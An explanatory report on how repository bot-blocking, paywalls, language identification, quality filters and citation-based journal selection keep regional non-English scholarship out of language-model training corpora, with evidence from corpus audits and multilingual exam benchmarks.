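Repositories that are free to read may still be inaccessible to crawlers. In April 2025 the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members about bots, many of them gathering text for AI companies. Amell (2025) reports that over 90% of the 66 repositories that responded had had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week. The bots request so many pages at once that they slow a repository down or knock it offline. NISO's *AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes a separate survey of 43 libraries, archives and museums, in which 39 had seen traffic rise over the past year and 27 had identified AI bots as the cause.

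Some repositories now block all automated access. This also shuts out the indexing services that help researchers find papers, according to a COAR statement quoted in LaLIST's *Open repositories are being profoundly impacted by AI bots and other crawlers* (2025). COAR has since published advice on less damaging defences, but it found no single solution, as Goldenberg-Hart reports in *Dealing with AI Bots*.

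Blocking probably works best against crawlers that follow a website's rules. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself and obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone. Many AI companies' bots ignore that file, and some hide their identity. A repository that tries to block AI bots may therefore disappear from the open corpora while a less scrupulous developer continues to copy it.

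It isn't clear how much scholarship this has removed from corpora, because COAR asked about disruption and neither survey measured the resulting losses. We can also learn little from the sample about the regions that matter most here. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) lists 44 responses from Europe, Canada and the United States, nine from Latin America, six from Asia and two from Africa. Small repositories in poorer countries may suffer more because they have weaker servers and fewer staff, or less if bots seldom find them.

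For the web as a whole, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5% of the top million websites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler in August and September 2025, and 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's. Only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study which found that models lose almost no general knowledge when their training data respects such exclusions. That is much less reassuring for a finding that appears in only one repository than for facts that appear on thousands of websites.

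Copyright can keep text out of shared corpora even after someone has collected it. Idahl and colleagues have the full text of their German documents but published only an index of web addresses and labels, because it is unclear whether European law lets them redistribute the text. Anyone who wants to train on the collection has to download the documents again, and only 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs are still available.

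### Subscriptions and licences

Some countries' scholarship is mostly behind a login. CNKI, the largest database of Chinese journals and theses, sells access to full texts by subscription. A crawler that follows public links would normally get only titles and abstracts. A corpus can therefore contain a lot of Chinese text but little Chinese scholarship.

Paywalls don't always keep crawlers out. A November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic found that Common Crawl held millions of articles from paywalled news websites, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The investigation concerned journalism, though, and a database that sends the full text only after a user logs in is harder to copy by accident.

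AI companies can also pay for access, and large academic publishers, including Taylor & Francis and Wiley, have licensed books and journals for AI training. These publishers work mainly in English, so their deals probably add English scholarship to corpora that already have plenty of it. A university journal in Kalimantan has no licensing department, and its articles are free to read anyway. In practice, their inclusion depends on whether a crawler finds the PDFs and a developer chooses to extract the text.

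### What the leading laboratories have

All of these measurements concern open corpora, while commercial models learn from private ones. The two partly overlap. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the crawl. PPC Land names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia among the companies that have used it.

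But developers can avoid Common Crawl's limits. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, which could download PDFs of any size. The companies can also afford better OCR than Hugging Face could, and they can buy material that no public crawler reaches. Even the Allen Institute, a non-profit, obtained the academic PDFs for Olmo 3 from somewhere other than Common Crawl. The losses in Foppiano's study may therefore be much smaller in the newest commercial models. They could also persist if the companies see little profit in collecting Indonesian agronomy, or if they collect it and then remove it. The companies don't publish enough about their corpora for outsiders to tell.

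The question is easier to answer for Common Crawl itself, because its index of addresses is public. Researchers could look up the websites of the 25,671 journals that Khanna and colleagues identified in the index and count, by language, how many articles the crawler stored and how many it cut short. This would measure the loss of scholarship at this step directly, rather than inferring it from German university websites or PDFs in general.

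## What do language filters remove?

A developer may have the full text of an article but exclude it from the corpus because of its language. Some developers want only English and drop everything else. Others want many languages but lose articles by mistake, because software identifies the language incorrectly or with too little confidence. For research in widely used languages such as Portuguese, English-only rules almost certainly remove far more than mistakes do. Mistakes matter most for small languages, especially those that resemble a bigger one.

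### How software guesses a language

Most language ID programs look at short sequences of characters, known as n-grams. The Indonesian word *lahan* (land), for instance, contains the three-letter sequences *lah*, *aha* and *han*. The program learns from sample texts how strongly each sequence indicates each language. It then combines the evidence from all the sequences in a new document to give each language a score, with the scores adding up to 1. The article from Kalimantan might score 0.60 for Indonesian, 0.37 for Malay, which is very similar to Indonesian, and 0.03 for everything else.

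The top score must then reach a threshold, which differs between corpora. According to *FineWeb2*, the older multilingual corpus CC-100 required a score of at least 0.5, while another, mC4, required 0.7. With the scores above, the Kalimantan article would get into CC-100 but not mC4, even though the program identified its language correctly.

The choice of program also limits which languages a corpus can contain. If the program has no label for a language, text in that language is mislabelled or discarded. The English corpus FineWeb used a program that recognises 176 languages, and its multilingual successor, FineWeb2, switched to GlotLID, which recognises 1,880. Larger neural networks can also identify languages, but *FineWeb2* judges them too slow and expensive to run on the whole web.

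The simple programs rarely fail on complete documents in major languages. In *CCpdf*, Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues (2023) tested four of them on 996 web PDFs labelled by hand. The program they chose recognised 82 of the 83 Portuguese documents and 73 of the 75 Spanish ones.

The language detector recognised only 100 of the 119 English documents, mainly because Turski and colleagues had guessed each file's language from its web address before running OCR, so some English documents went through software set up for Arabic. Average F1 was 94% overall and 98% among files where the OCR language was right. This kind of error is especially likely to affect English-language research from countries that mostly use another language, because its web address suggests the wrong language.

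### Keeping only English

The clearest count of research papers lost to an English-only rule is in *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which describes a collection of 81.1 million papers for text mining and for training language models. Lo and colleagues built the collection from Semantic Scholar's records and removed 15.2 million papers as not English. An earlier filter had removed 80.0 million records with almost no text, so the language filter took out about 16% of the roughly 96 million papers that reached it. Ebrahimi and Church later found that a similar share of Semantic Scholar abstracts, 15%, were in other languages.

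The filter kept only English papers to reduce errors made by the software that split papers into sections and references. It required an English score of at least 0.9, which may also have removed some papers that were mostly in English. However, most of the records had no full text, so articles in other languages could still have passed if they had an English abstract.

Ettinger and colleagues applied a similar rule six years later. For the web pages in Olmo 3's corpus, they kept only documents that a language ID program had found to contain English. They collected their 238 million PDFs with a crawler that concentrated on academic websites and paper repositories. They then used a program called Lingua to remove non-English files from the PDFs with digital text, and removed others in a later check.

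The first round of processing left 160 million PDFs. It must have removed less than a third of the files in the collection for their language, because it also removed spam and files that the extraction software couldn't handle.

The technical reason for leaving out Indonesian has weakened since 2019, because OCR is now about as accurate on Indonesian as on English. A developer may still see little benefit in keeping Indonesian text. Ettinger and colleagues chose their mix of text by training many tiny models on different mixes and comparing their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The knowledge tests are in English, so adding Indonesian agronomy would probably not improve the scores.

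Other open models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, are multilingual by design. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Apertus in every main category, for example by 74.5 to 70.0 on multiple-choice questions in science and medicine. The models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that dropping other languages helped Olmo 3. English tests also don't measure what Apertus gained from its other languages, so a developer who relies on them will tend to undervalue text in those languages.

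An Indonesian article missing from Olmo 3's corpus could still be in FineWeb2 and reach a multilingual model that way. Commercial assistants answer in many languages, so their developers must keep a good deal of non-English text.

### Why small languages fill up with the wrong text

A language ID program can do very well in tests and still produce a useless corpus. The tests usually contain similar amounts of text in each language, while the web is mostly in a few languages. What matters for the corpus is precision, the share of documents labelled as a language that are really in it. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, calculate it as follows:

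precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

Here x is the language's share of the crawl. Recall, r, is the share of its documents that the program finds. The false positive rate, f, is the share of all other documents that the program wrongly assigns to the language.

Suppose that one document in 10,000 is in the language (x = 0.0001), that the program finds 95% of them (r = 0.95), and that it wrongly labels one in 1,000 of the others as being in the language (f = 0.001). A crawl of a million documents then contains 100 in the language, and the program finds 95. It also wrongly labels about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Of the roughly 1,095 documents with that label, 95, or about 9%, are in the language. If the language made up 1% of the crawl, the same program would have a precision of about 91%.

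Caswell and colleagues at Google tried to build a web corpus in over a thousand languages. Their language identifier covered 1,629 languages and had a median F1 of 97.9% on test data. But for many of the smaller languages, only about 5% of the web text they collected was in the right language. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. Several of the letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo. The text labelled as Varhadi, from India, included large amounts of text from badly decoded PDFs.

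The published corpora of the time had similar problems. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora, and 15 of the samples contained no correct sentences. When larger languages counted for more, 93% of the sampled mC4 sentences were acceptable and 2% were in the wrong language. When every language counted equally, the figures were 72% and 16%. This gap shows that the errors were concentrated in the smaller languages, but 72% is not an estimate for all languages because the volunteers deliberately included many of the smallest corpora.

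These audits covered web text of every kind and examined only what the corpora contained. They matter for scholarship because developers tightened their filters to keep out the wrong text, and tighter filters also remove text in the right language.

### What stricter filters throw away

Suppose the developer in the example raises the threshold, so that the program mislabels only one in 10,000 of the other documents but finds just 60% of the right ones. Precision rises from 9% to about 38%, but the corpus loses 40 of the 100 documents that belong in it, compared with five before.

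FineWeb2 sets a separate minimum confidence score for each language, because language identification programs tend to give some languages lower scores than others. The minimum is one standard deviation below the median score of the documents labeled as that language, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For example, if the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.10, documents need a score of at least 0.85.

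*FineWeb2* tested thresholds in nine languages by training small models on the text each threshold kept, then testing the models on reading comprehension, general knowledge and similar subjects. Scores were adjusted so that guessing earns zero. The formula gives a threshold of 0.3 for Swahili, which removes 64.2% of the documents labelled as that language. The average score still rose from 8.8% to 10.9%, so a lot of the discarded text was probably not usable Swahili.

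The formula worked less well for Hindi. Models did best when the filter removed 5–10% of the documents, but the formula's threshold of 0.68 removes just over 20%. The difference in scores was only about half a point and may be noise. Since the team judged thresholds by test scores, the results don't show how much genuine Swahili or Hindi the filters removed. A filter could remove a Hindi thesis on local irrigation without changing those scores.

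Raising the threshold doesn't help much when the wrong text also scores highly, so FineWeb2 adds word lists for the most contaminated languages. A word goes on a language's list if more than 85% of its uses in a multilingual reference collection are in that language. The filter drops any document that contains none of the listed words. Some lists were too short, and the one for Nigerian Pidgin removed genuine text. The team therefore kept documents whose web address contained a clue to the language, such as "naija" or ".ng".

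To check the method, native speakers read 2,000 documents in each of three languages. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages that *FineWeb2* reports.

| Language | In the right language before the word list | In the right language after it | Genuine documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.10% | 27.21% | 2 of 42 |
| Bavarian | 69.45% | 94.90% | 31 of 1,389 |
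| Moroccan Arabic | 1.75% | 4.14% | 4 of 35 |

The word lists removed few genuine documents, although the counts for Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic are too small to give a reliable rate. After filtering, most of the text labeled Gilaki and nearly all of the text labeled Moroccan Arabic was still not in those languages. The speakers read only documents that had already passed language ID, so the table leaves out any genuine text that scored too low to pass.

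A full-length article should pass a word list more easily than a short web page, because it needs to contain only one listed word. Its language score is a bigger worry. According to *FineWeb2*, the Bible is often the only clean text available for training a detector to recognise a small language. A detector trained on scripture might well give a low score to an article about soil chemistry. *FineWeb2* didn't test this, but its corpora for small languages do look narrow. In 70% of its 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The paper attributes this partly to the detector's training text and partly to how little else is online.

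### What a recent audit found in Slovak

Slovak has about five million speakers and is very close to Czech, which makes it a good test of current filters. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), an AI model searched the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2 for systematic defects and wrote rules to find them. A native speaker then judged samples without knowing which rule had selected each document.

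Two of the rules were designed to match Czech, or a mixture of Czech and Slovak. They matched 0.12% and 0.17% of the corpus, and the speaker judged 9 of 17 and 17 of 21 sampled documents, respectively, to be defective. The rules may miss other Czech text, but on this evidence the contamination is far lower than what Caswell and Kreutzer found in smaller languages.

The biggest defect, a network of machine-generated web pages, had little to do with language. It supplied 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and its average language score was 0.98, well above the Slovak threshold of 0.667. The score measures only how clearly a text resembles Slovak, so a journal article with an English abstract and a long list of foreign references could easily score lower.

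Šuppa and colleagues tried three language identification programs on 36 deliberately difficult Slovak sentences, from a benchmark whose Czech and Slovak sentences have a median length of only 24 characters. FastText got 22% right, Lingua 67% and langdetect 69%. These results are a poor guide to how the programs would do on a twelve-page article, which gives them far more evidence, but they are more relevant to a title or a short catalogue record.

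A language filter that confuses two related languages doesn't always remove the document. If a developer collects both Czech and Slovak, a Slovak thesis labelled as Czech still reaches the model. The developer loses the thesis only if they want only Slovak, or if the filter splits its confidence between the two languages and both scores fall below the threshold. The audit can't show how often such losses happen, because it covered only documents that had passed the filter.

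### Articles that mix languages

Of the 996 PDFs that Turski and colleagues labelled, 27 contained more than one language, and 23 of those included English. The share is probably much higher among journal articles, because articles in other languages often have English abstracts. All the programs the team tested return a single language per document.

An English abstract should make little difference in a full article. If the Kalimantan article has 4,000 words and its abstract has 250, only about 6% of the text is English. The reference list could matter more because, as Pradier and colleagues found, even Indonesian researchers cite mostly English work. The program would probably still label the article Indonesian, but with less confidence. A lower score could exclude an article in a language with a high threshold, such as Russian or Thai, for which FineWeb2 requires 0.9.

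Caswell and colleagues handled mixed-language documents by labelling the language of each sentence, taking the most common label as the document's language, and removing the sentences that didn't match. In an Indonesian article with an English abstract, this would keep the body and cut the abstract. They acknowledge that the method may have lost genuine text on multilingual pages, but they don't estimate how much.

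*FineWeb2* used Wikipedia to list the most common words in each language, and its filter requires every document to contain at least two of them. For Dagbani, spoken in Ghana, the list included many English words because Dagbani Wikipedia contained untranslated English articles. Two terabytes of text, most of it English and German, passed as Dagbani. The *FineWeb2* team then removed English articles from its Wikipedia data, along with notes and references, which are sometimes in other languages. With the corrected list, the filter rejected over 99% of the supposed Dagbani text. This shows that stray English can corrupt a filter, but not how a reference list affects an article's own language score.

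There is even less evidence about formulas, because none of these audits tested papers with many of them. An equation contains few letter sequences that point to any language, so a paper full of equations gives the program fewer clues to its language. GlotLID has special labels for noise, including badly decoded PDFs, and might assign one of them to a page of garbled equations.

Transliterated names are probably a minor problem in a long article, because they make up so little of the text. A whole text in an unexpected script causes more trouble. Most of what Caswell and colleagues collected as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because their program had learned to recognise those languages only in Cyrillic. Missing accents can have a similar effect. In a pilot by Šuppa and colleagues, all three language ID programs mistook informal Slovak without accents for Czech, according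 to the AI model's report.

The web page that displays an article's abstract may be more likely to be filtered out than the article itself. Many journals show the abstract in two languages, so the page can be roughly half English and half Indonesian. FineWeb keeps the page only if English scores at least 0.65. FineWeb2 excludes English, so it keeps the page only if Indonesian is the top-scoring language and its score is high enough. An evenly divided page could fail both tests, and if the crawler never stored the PDF, neither corpus would contain any trace of the article.

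## Do quality filters discard regional scholarship?

Most quality filters probably favour a journal article over an average web page, because developers use them to remove adverts, spam and product lists. But they can still discard the article, since developers often keep only the best-scoring tenth of the text in a language, and some popular scores measure how well a page would suit a school lesson. The evidence on regional scholarship is indirect, coming from English websites and tests of finished models. None of these studies measured what share of non-English articles or theses a filter removes.

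### Rules about lines and symbols

The simplest filters rely on counts. The rules written for Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, check a document's length, repetition, symbols and whether it contains common English words such as "the" and "with". Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, began with these rules and looked for better ones by comparing over 50 statistics in cleaner and dirtier samples of web text. They tried 16 new rules and kept three, which drop a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the three removed about 22% of the tokens in a test crawl.

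Tables can make a research article fail such rules. Suppose extraction software turns the Kalimantan article into 500 lines of ordinary text and puts each of 1,200 table cells on its own line. About 71% of the lines are then short, and the third rule drops the article. Penedo and colleagues set their thresholds for English web pages, so a careful developer would change them for PDFs or for other languages. Thai, for instance, doesn't normally end sentences with a full stop.

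FineWeb also drops any document that contains a curly bracket, a rule from an older corpus, C4. Curly brackets usually indicate computer code, but they also appear in LaTeX, the typesetting language many researchers use for equations. If a journal's web page displays raw LaTeX, a single equation could cause the filter to drop the page.

### Scoring by resemblance

Other filters compare each document with text that the developer already considers good. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer takes equal numbers of documents from a trusted reference set, such as Wikipedia, and from the web crawl. Software converts each document into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, and a classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The developer then uses the classifier to score the documents in the crawl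 and keeps the top fraction.

An ideal classifier of this kind would give a document the score

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

where p(reference) is how common such a document is in the reference set and p(web) is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose that research articles make up 3% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl, while news stories make up 10% and 5%. The research articles score 3/3.1, or about 0.97, and the news stories score 10/15, or about 0.67. The research articles win even though the reference set contains more news, because they are so rare on the ordinary web.

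Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect in practice. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of text, using several reference sets. As the filter became stricter, scores on a test of school science generally improved, but the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference texts, except when the reference set consisted of the test's own questions. A strict filter mostly removed text that looked like the ordinary web, and what remained didn't necessarily look like the reference set.

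This is fairly good news for regional scholarship. An Indonesian article on soil chemistry could score well even if the reference set contains no Indonesian research, as long as it doesn't read like a shop or gossip site. Filters are more likely to discard a badly scanned article, because garbled text looks like noise.

Perplexity filters use a language model instead of a classifier. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text. CCNet, the software behind several older corpora, measures it with a simple model trained on Wikipedia, and developers have then discarded the third or two thirds of the text with the highest perplexity. Latin species names and the names of local soil types would raise an article's perplexity. This effect could be stronger in a language with a small Wikipedia, where the model has seen few technical terms.

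### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

The broadest test of these filters on real websites is *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. It used the "about" pages to sort the sites into 50 topics and to identify a country for 63% of the sites. It then ran another randomly chosen page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for language.

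The filters score pages on different scales, so Lucy and colleagues compared the 10% of pages that each filter scored highest. If a filter's scores didn't depend on topic, it would keep about 10% of the pages on every topic.

A classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia kept 26% of the pages from sites about research and universities. Classifiers trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, and on a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, each kept 22%. The Wikipedia perplexity filter kept 20%, which suggests that unusual vocabulary didn't count too heavily against academic sites. A classifier trained only on pages linked from Reddit kept news, books and software most often, and research wasn't among its top five topics.

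Humanities pages also did well under the filters. The classifier trained on the mixture kept 34% of pages from the websites of self-described historians. Gopher's rules removed only 19% of pages from legal websites, compared with 47% from women's fashion sites.

The language filters produced a different pattern. Every page in the sample had already passed one test for English, but one filter, CLD2, still removed about 8% of research and university pages, compared with 5.2% of all pages. It was also 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Part of this gap came from subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and similar products, which scored badly everywhere. But all four language filters still gave pages from Asia the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

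When they read the paragraphs that the software had labelled as not English, they found that some were in English but full of the names of people, products and places. Others were in another language, often because the page gave the same content in two languages. Journal pages with bilingual abstracts run the same risk.

This study shows that several quality filters favour academic websites in English, which makes a general bias against scholarship unlikely. But a random page from a university website is more likely to describe a course or a building than a field trial. Every page in the study was also mostly in English, so the study can't show how a Portuguese or Indonesian article would score against other text in its own language.

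### A score meant for schools

Since 2024 many developers have used another kind of score, supplied by a large language model. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and applied it to all of FineWeb. The pages that scored at least 3 make up FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

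The rating prompt asks how useful a page would be for teaching at "primary school to grade school levels". A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic and its third for introducing concepts from the school curriculum. It earns the fourth only if it isn't too advanced for grade school students, and the fifth only if it has no complex content. Penedo and colleagues chose this level because they didn't want the model to favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.

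A good specialist paper in any language should score badly by these criteria. The Kalimantan article would probably get a point or two for its basic information about acid soil. It might not get a third, because few schools teach when to transplant rice on swampland.

The filter made models better at predicting research papers. Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. Perplexity was lower with FineWeb-Edu, falling from 12.2 to 10.2 on one collection of academic papers and from 32.3 to 23.4 on papers from the research archive arXiv. On Wikipedia's agriculture articles, it rose from 13.9 to 15.0.

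The classifier may have kept more technical writing than the prompt intended. Or the filter may have removed most papers but kept enough formal, explanatory prose to help a model predict the text of papers. The perplexity figures fit both explanations, but only the first would make a finding that appears in a single article more likely to stay in the corpus.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects. The share of documents in the business, finance and law category fell by 3.2 percentage points, while the share in history, culture and politics rose by 2.2. Much of the lost text was probably commercial, but a commentary on land law might also score badly.

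English papers have a second way into a corpus. A paper rejected by a filter for educational web pages could still reach Olmo 3, for example, through its separate, English-only collection of academic PDFs. An Indonesian article is usually filtered alongside web pages or general PDFs, so a filter designed around school lessons is more likely to keep it out of the corpus.

### Using the scores in other languages

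Developers now apply the school-level prompt well beyond English. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had 15 people rate 511 English web pages using this prompt, and translated the pages into 35 languages, nearly all European. They used the ratings to choose three large language models, which then rated up to 500,000 real web pages in each language. Finally, they trained small classifiers to reproduce the models' ratings.

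Ali and colleagues tested the classifiers by training models with 2 billion parameters in 13 of the languages and comparing the results with those from FineWeb2's rules. At a lenient cut-off, the classifiers kept 4.8% more tokens than the rules did and improved final test results by 4.6%. At a stricter cut-off, they kept 15.8% fewer tokens and improved the results by 7.2%. A learned filter can evidently keep more text than simple rules do and still improve the model.

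The classifiers also worked in Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which they had not been trained on. But the tests in the 13 European languages were versions of well-known English benchmarks, so they measure little regional knowledge. The human raters had judged only pages originally written in English, and nobody checked whether the method recognises a good Slovak or Turkish research report.

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, did test regional knowledge. They trained classifiers to separate random web text from good examples, including encyclopedia text, chatbot answers and exam questions, in many languages. They then trained billion-parameter models in French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese and tested them on INCLUDE, the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0.

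The French model scored 38.7% on INCLUDE without a classifier, 42.2% when the multilingual classifier kept the top 10% of the text, and 47.3% when it kept 15%. The corresponding Spanish scores were 34.9%, 38.9% and 40.4%. The usual 10% cut-off may therefore have discarded useful regional material. In Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% gave better overall results than repeating a smaller selection of 10% or 20%.

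INCLUDE isn't a neutral test here, because its questions were among the examples of good text that the classifier learned from. This should matter less for the comparison between 10% and 15%, since the same classifier ranked the documents both times. The results also vary by chance. Retraining the classifier with a different random sample changed the average French score across all tests by 0.8 points, while moving from 10% to 15% raised it by only 1.5 points.

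### Evidence against a general bias

An English idea of quality might still put text from elsewhere at a disadvantage. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues tested this in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). They translated about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They then trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. One version imitated FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and another imitated DCLM's, which gives high scores to text resembling instructions and explanations.

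The adapted version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier was compared with a multilingual classifier from Turki and colleagues, which was trained on examples in many languages. Each kept the top 10% of text. Billion-parameter models trained separately in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese averaged 36.0% on INCLUDE with the adapted classifier and 35.3% with the multilingual one. The multilingual classifier should have had an advantage because its training data contained INCLUDE questions, so the similar scores are good evidence that using an English standard did little extra harm in these languages.

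The two classifiers also led to nearly equal scores on CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 61.6% with the adapted classifier and 61.4% with the multilingual one. The results for single countries are too noisy to interpret. The scores on France were 57.1% and 64.3%, which would be a difference of one question if the test had only 14 about France. A third classifier, trained only on English documents, did slightly worse, averaging 59.3%.

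These comparisons can show whether an adapted English filter is worse than a multilingual one, but not whether quality filtering itself removes regional knowledge, because both models learned from filtered text. If both filters discarded every agronomy paper, the models' scores could still match.

Sabolčec and colleagues also trained models without a quality classifier and reported the models' INCLUDE scores. The training text had still passed the ordinary filtering rules.

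| Model size | No quality classifier | Multilingual classifier | Adapted from FineWeb-Edu | Adapted from DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.2% | 29.6% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 3 billion | 30.1% | 30.9% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| 8 billion | 38.0% | 38.6% | 38.2% | 38.6% |

Filtering never lowered the score, though the gains were small and the smallest models did little better than guessing. If filters badly damaged regional knowledge in general, some sign of it should have appeared here.

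However, the design may hide losses of rare facts. Every model of a given size was trained on the same number of tokens, so a model trained without the classifier also missed most of the corpus, and its training data included more poor text in place of some good text. A developer working in a small language would often use all the text available, so a filter would remove documents from the training data. The models with 8 billion parameters had also been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the comparison began, and the filters affected only the last 63 billion, less than 1% of the total.

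A fixed cut-off is another risk. The adapted classifier could still tell good text from bad in languages it hadn't learned from, but it scored text in those languages lower overall, so a threshold such as FineWeb-Edu's minimum of 3 would remove too much of it. Sabolčec and colleagues and Ali and colleagues avoid this by setting the cut-off separately for each language or classifier, according to the range of scores.

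A finished corpus can't show what share of scholarship the filters removed, because that depends on how much there was before. Idahl and colleagues found billions of tokens of research text in the German part of FineWeb2, so the rules clearly don't remove it all. Someone could measure the removal rate by running the public classifiers on a known set of journal articles. Comparing Indonesian articles with English ones from the same fields would show whether a filter penalises the language or just the specialist content.

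### Choosing journals by their citations

Developers who build a corpus from academic databases can also judge an article by its journal. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model for science that Meta trained partly on 48 million papers and abstracts. When selecting papers from Semantic Scholar, the researchers divided the number of citations each journal had received by the number of papers it had published, and left out every journal that scored below 1. A journal with 200 papers and 150 citations would score 0.75, so all its papers would be excluded, however good some of them were.

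This is an explicit filter for prestige. It works against journals that serve a small readership, and probably more so if the database misses citations from other regional journals. Taylor and colleagues also excluded all non-English papers, but switching to English wouldn't have been enough to get a regional journal included, because it would still have needed the citations.

Taylor and colleagues also left out entire fields, including economics, geography, history, political science and sociology, citing concerns about quality. They dropped journals with words such as "law" or "religion" in their titles too. English research is least likely to replace work in other languages in subjects like law and local history. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that they could probably relax some of these rules in future.

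Galactica did badly on some of the excluded subjects. Its largest version scored 72.6% on sociology questions, compared with 91.0% for Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind. But it also scored lower on clinical knowledge, with 59.2% to Chinchilla's 75.1%, although its corpus included a great deal of medical research. Chinchilla was trained on a much broader range of text, so the missing sociology papers may explain only part of the gap in sociology.

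## Do models know less of what is recorded only in local-language sources?

Models do worse on facts recorded mainly in local sources than on facts that English sources document well. The reason is harder to establish, because a model may never have learned a fact, or may have learned it but fail to recall it in the language of the question. Only the first problem calls for adding missing text.

Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and Wikipedia articles, which are stand-ins for scholarship. A fact in a school exam usually appears in textbooks, past papers and revision websites, while a research finding may appear in only one article. Models probably do worse on regional research than on regional exams, but exam scores can't show by how much.

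### Exams from 86 countries

*INCLUDE-2.0* contains over 220,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them new, in 91 languages. They come from school and university exams and from tests for professional certificates and regional licences, such as driving licences. They cover 29 subjects, including law, medicine and history but not agriculture. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, sorted the questions into four types. The table shows how often three commercial models, all since superseded, chose the correct answer from four options when the question was in its original language.

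| Type of question | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere, as in physics | 78.7% | 81.1% | 77.0% |
| Region-conditional | The answer depends on the country, as with the voting age | 76.2% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Region-anchored | A fact about a place that English sources document well, such as a major treaty | 86.1% | 86.4% | 83.3% |
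| Region-embedded | A fact found mainly in local or specialised sources, such as a detail of a folk custom | 72.5% | 75.2% | 67.0% |

The four commercial models, including one smaller model, scored an average of 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. The open models scored 14.4 points lower. The largest drops exceeded 20 points. Qwen 3-8B, a small Chinese model, fell from 61.6% to 38.8%.

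Part of the drop may come from differences in question difficulty. All four commercial models scored highest on region-anchored questions, higher even than on region-agnostic questions about physics or mathematics. Compared with the region-agnostic questions, the average loss on region-embedded ones is only about 8 points.

The labels could also exaggerate the drop. GPT-5.5 judged whether English reference sources reliably document each fact, and it may have been more likely to answer no when it didn't recognise the fact. Two human experts who independently labelled 100 of the questions agreed with each other on 76% and with GPT-5.5 on about 80%, so the labels are reasonable but far from exact. Nobody has yet checked them against a count of how often the facts appear in English sources.

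### Facts that models miss in both languages

The test includes an English translation of every question. If a model fails a question in Hausa but gets it right in English, it must have some access to the answer. *INCLUDE-2.0* calls a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models did no better than guessing in either language. These questions are the most likely to test facts that the models never learned, and they make up 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions.

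They cluster in particular countries. The share was 34.2% of the 5,708 questions from Ghana, 30.0% of the 8,406 from Nigeria and 25.3% of the 2,013 from Ethiopia. Qatar, Israel and Hungary had shares above 30%, but each had at most 259 questions.

Ghana and Nigeria are poor examples of missing non-English scholarship because researchers in both countries publish mostly in English. The exam questions are in languages such as Ga, Twi, Igala and Tyap, which have very little academic literature. The models' failures on these questions probably have more to do with how little text of any kind exists in those languages.

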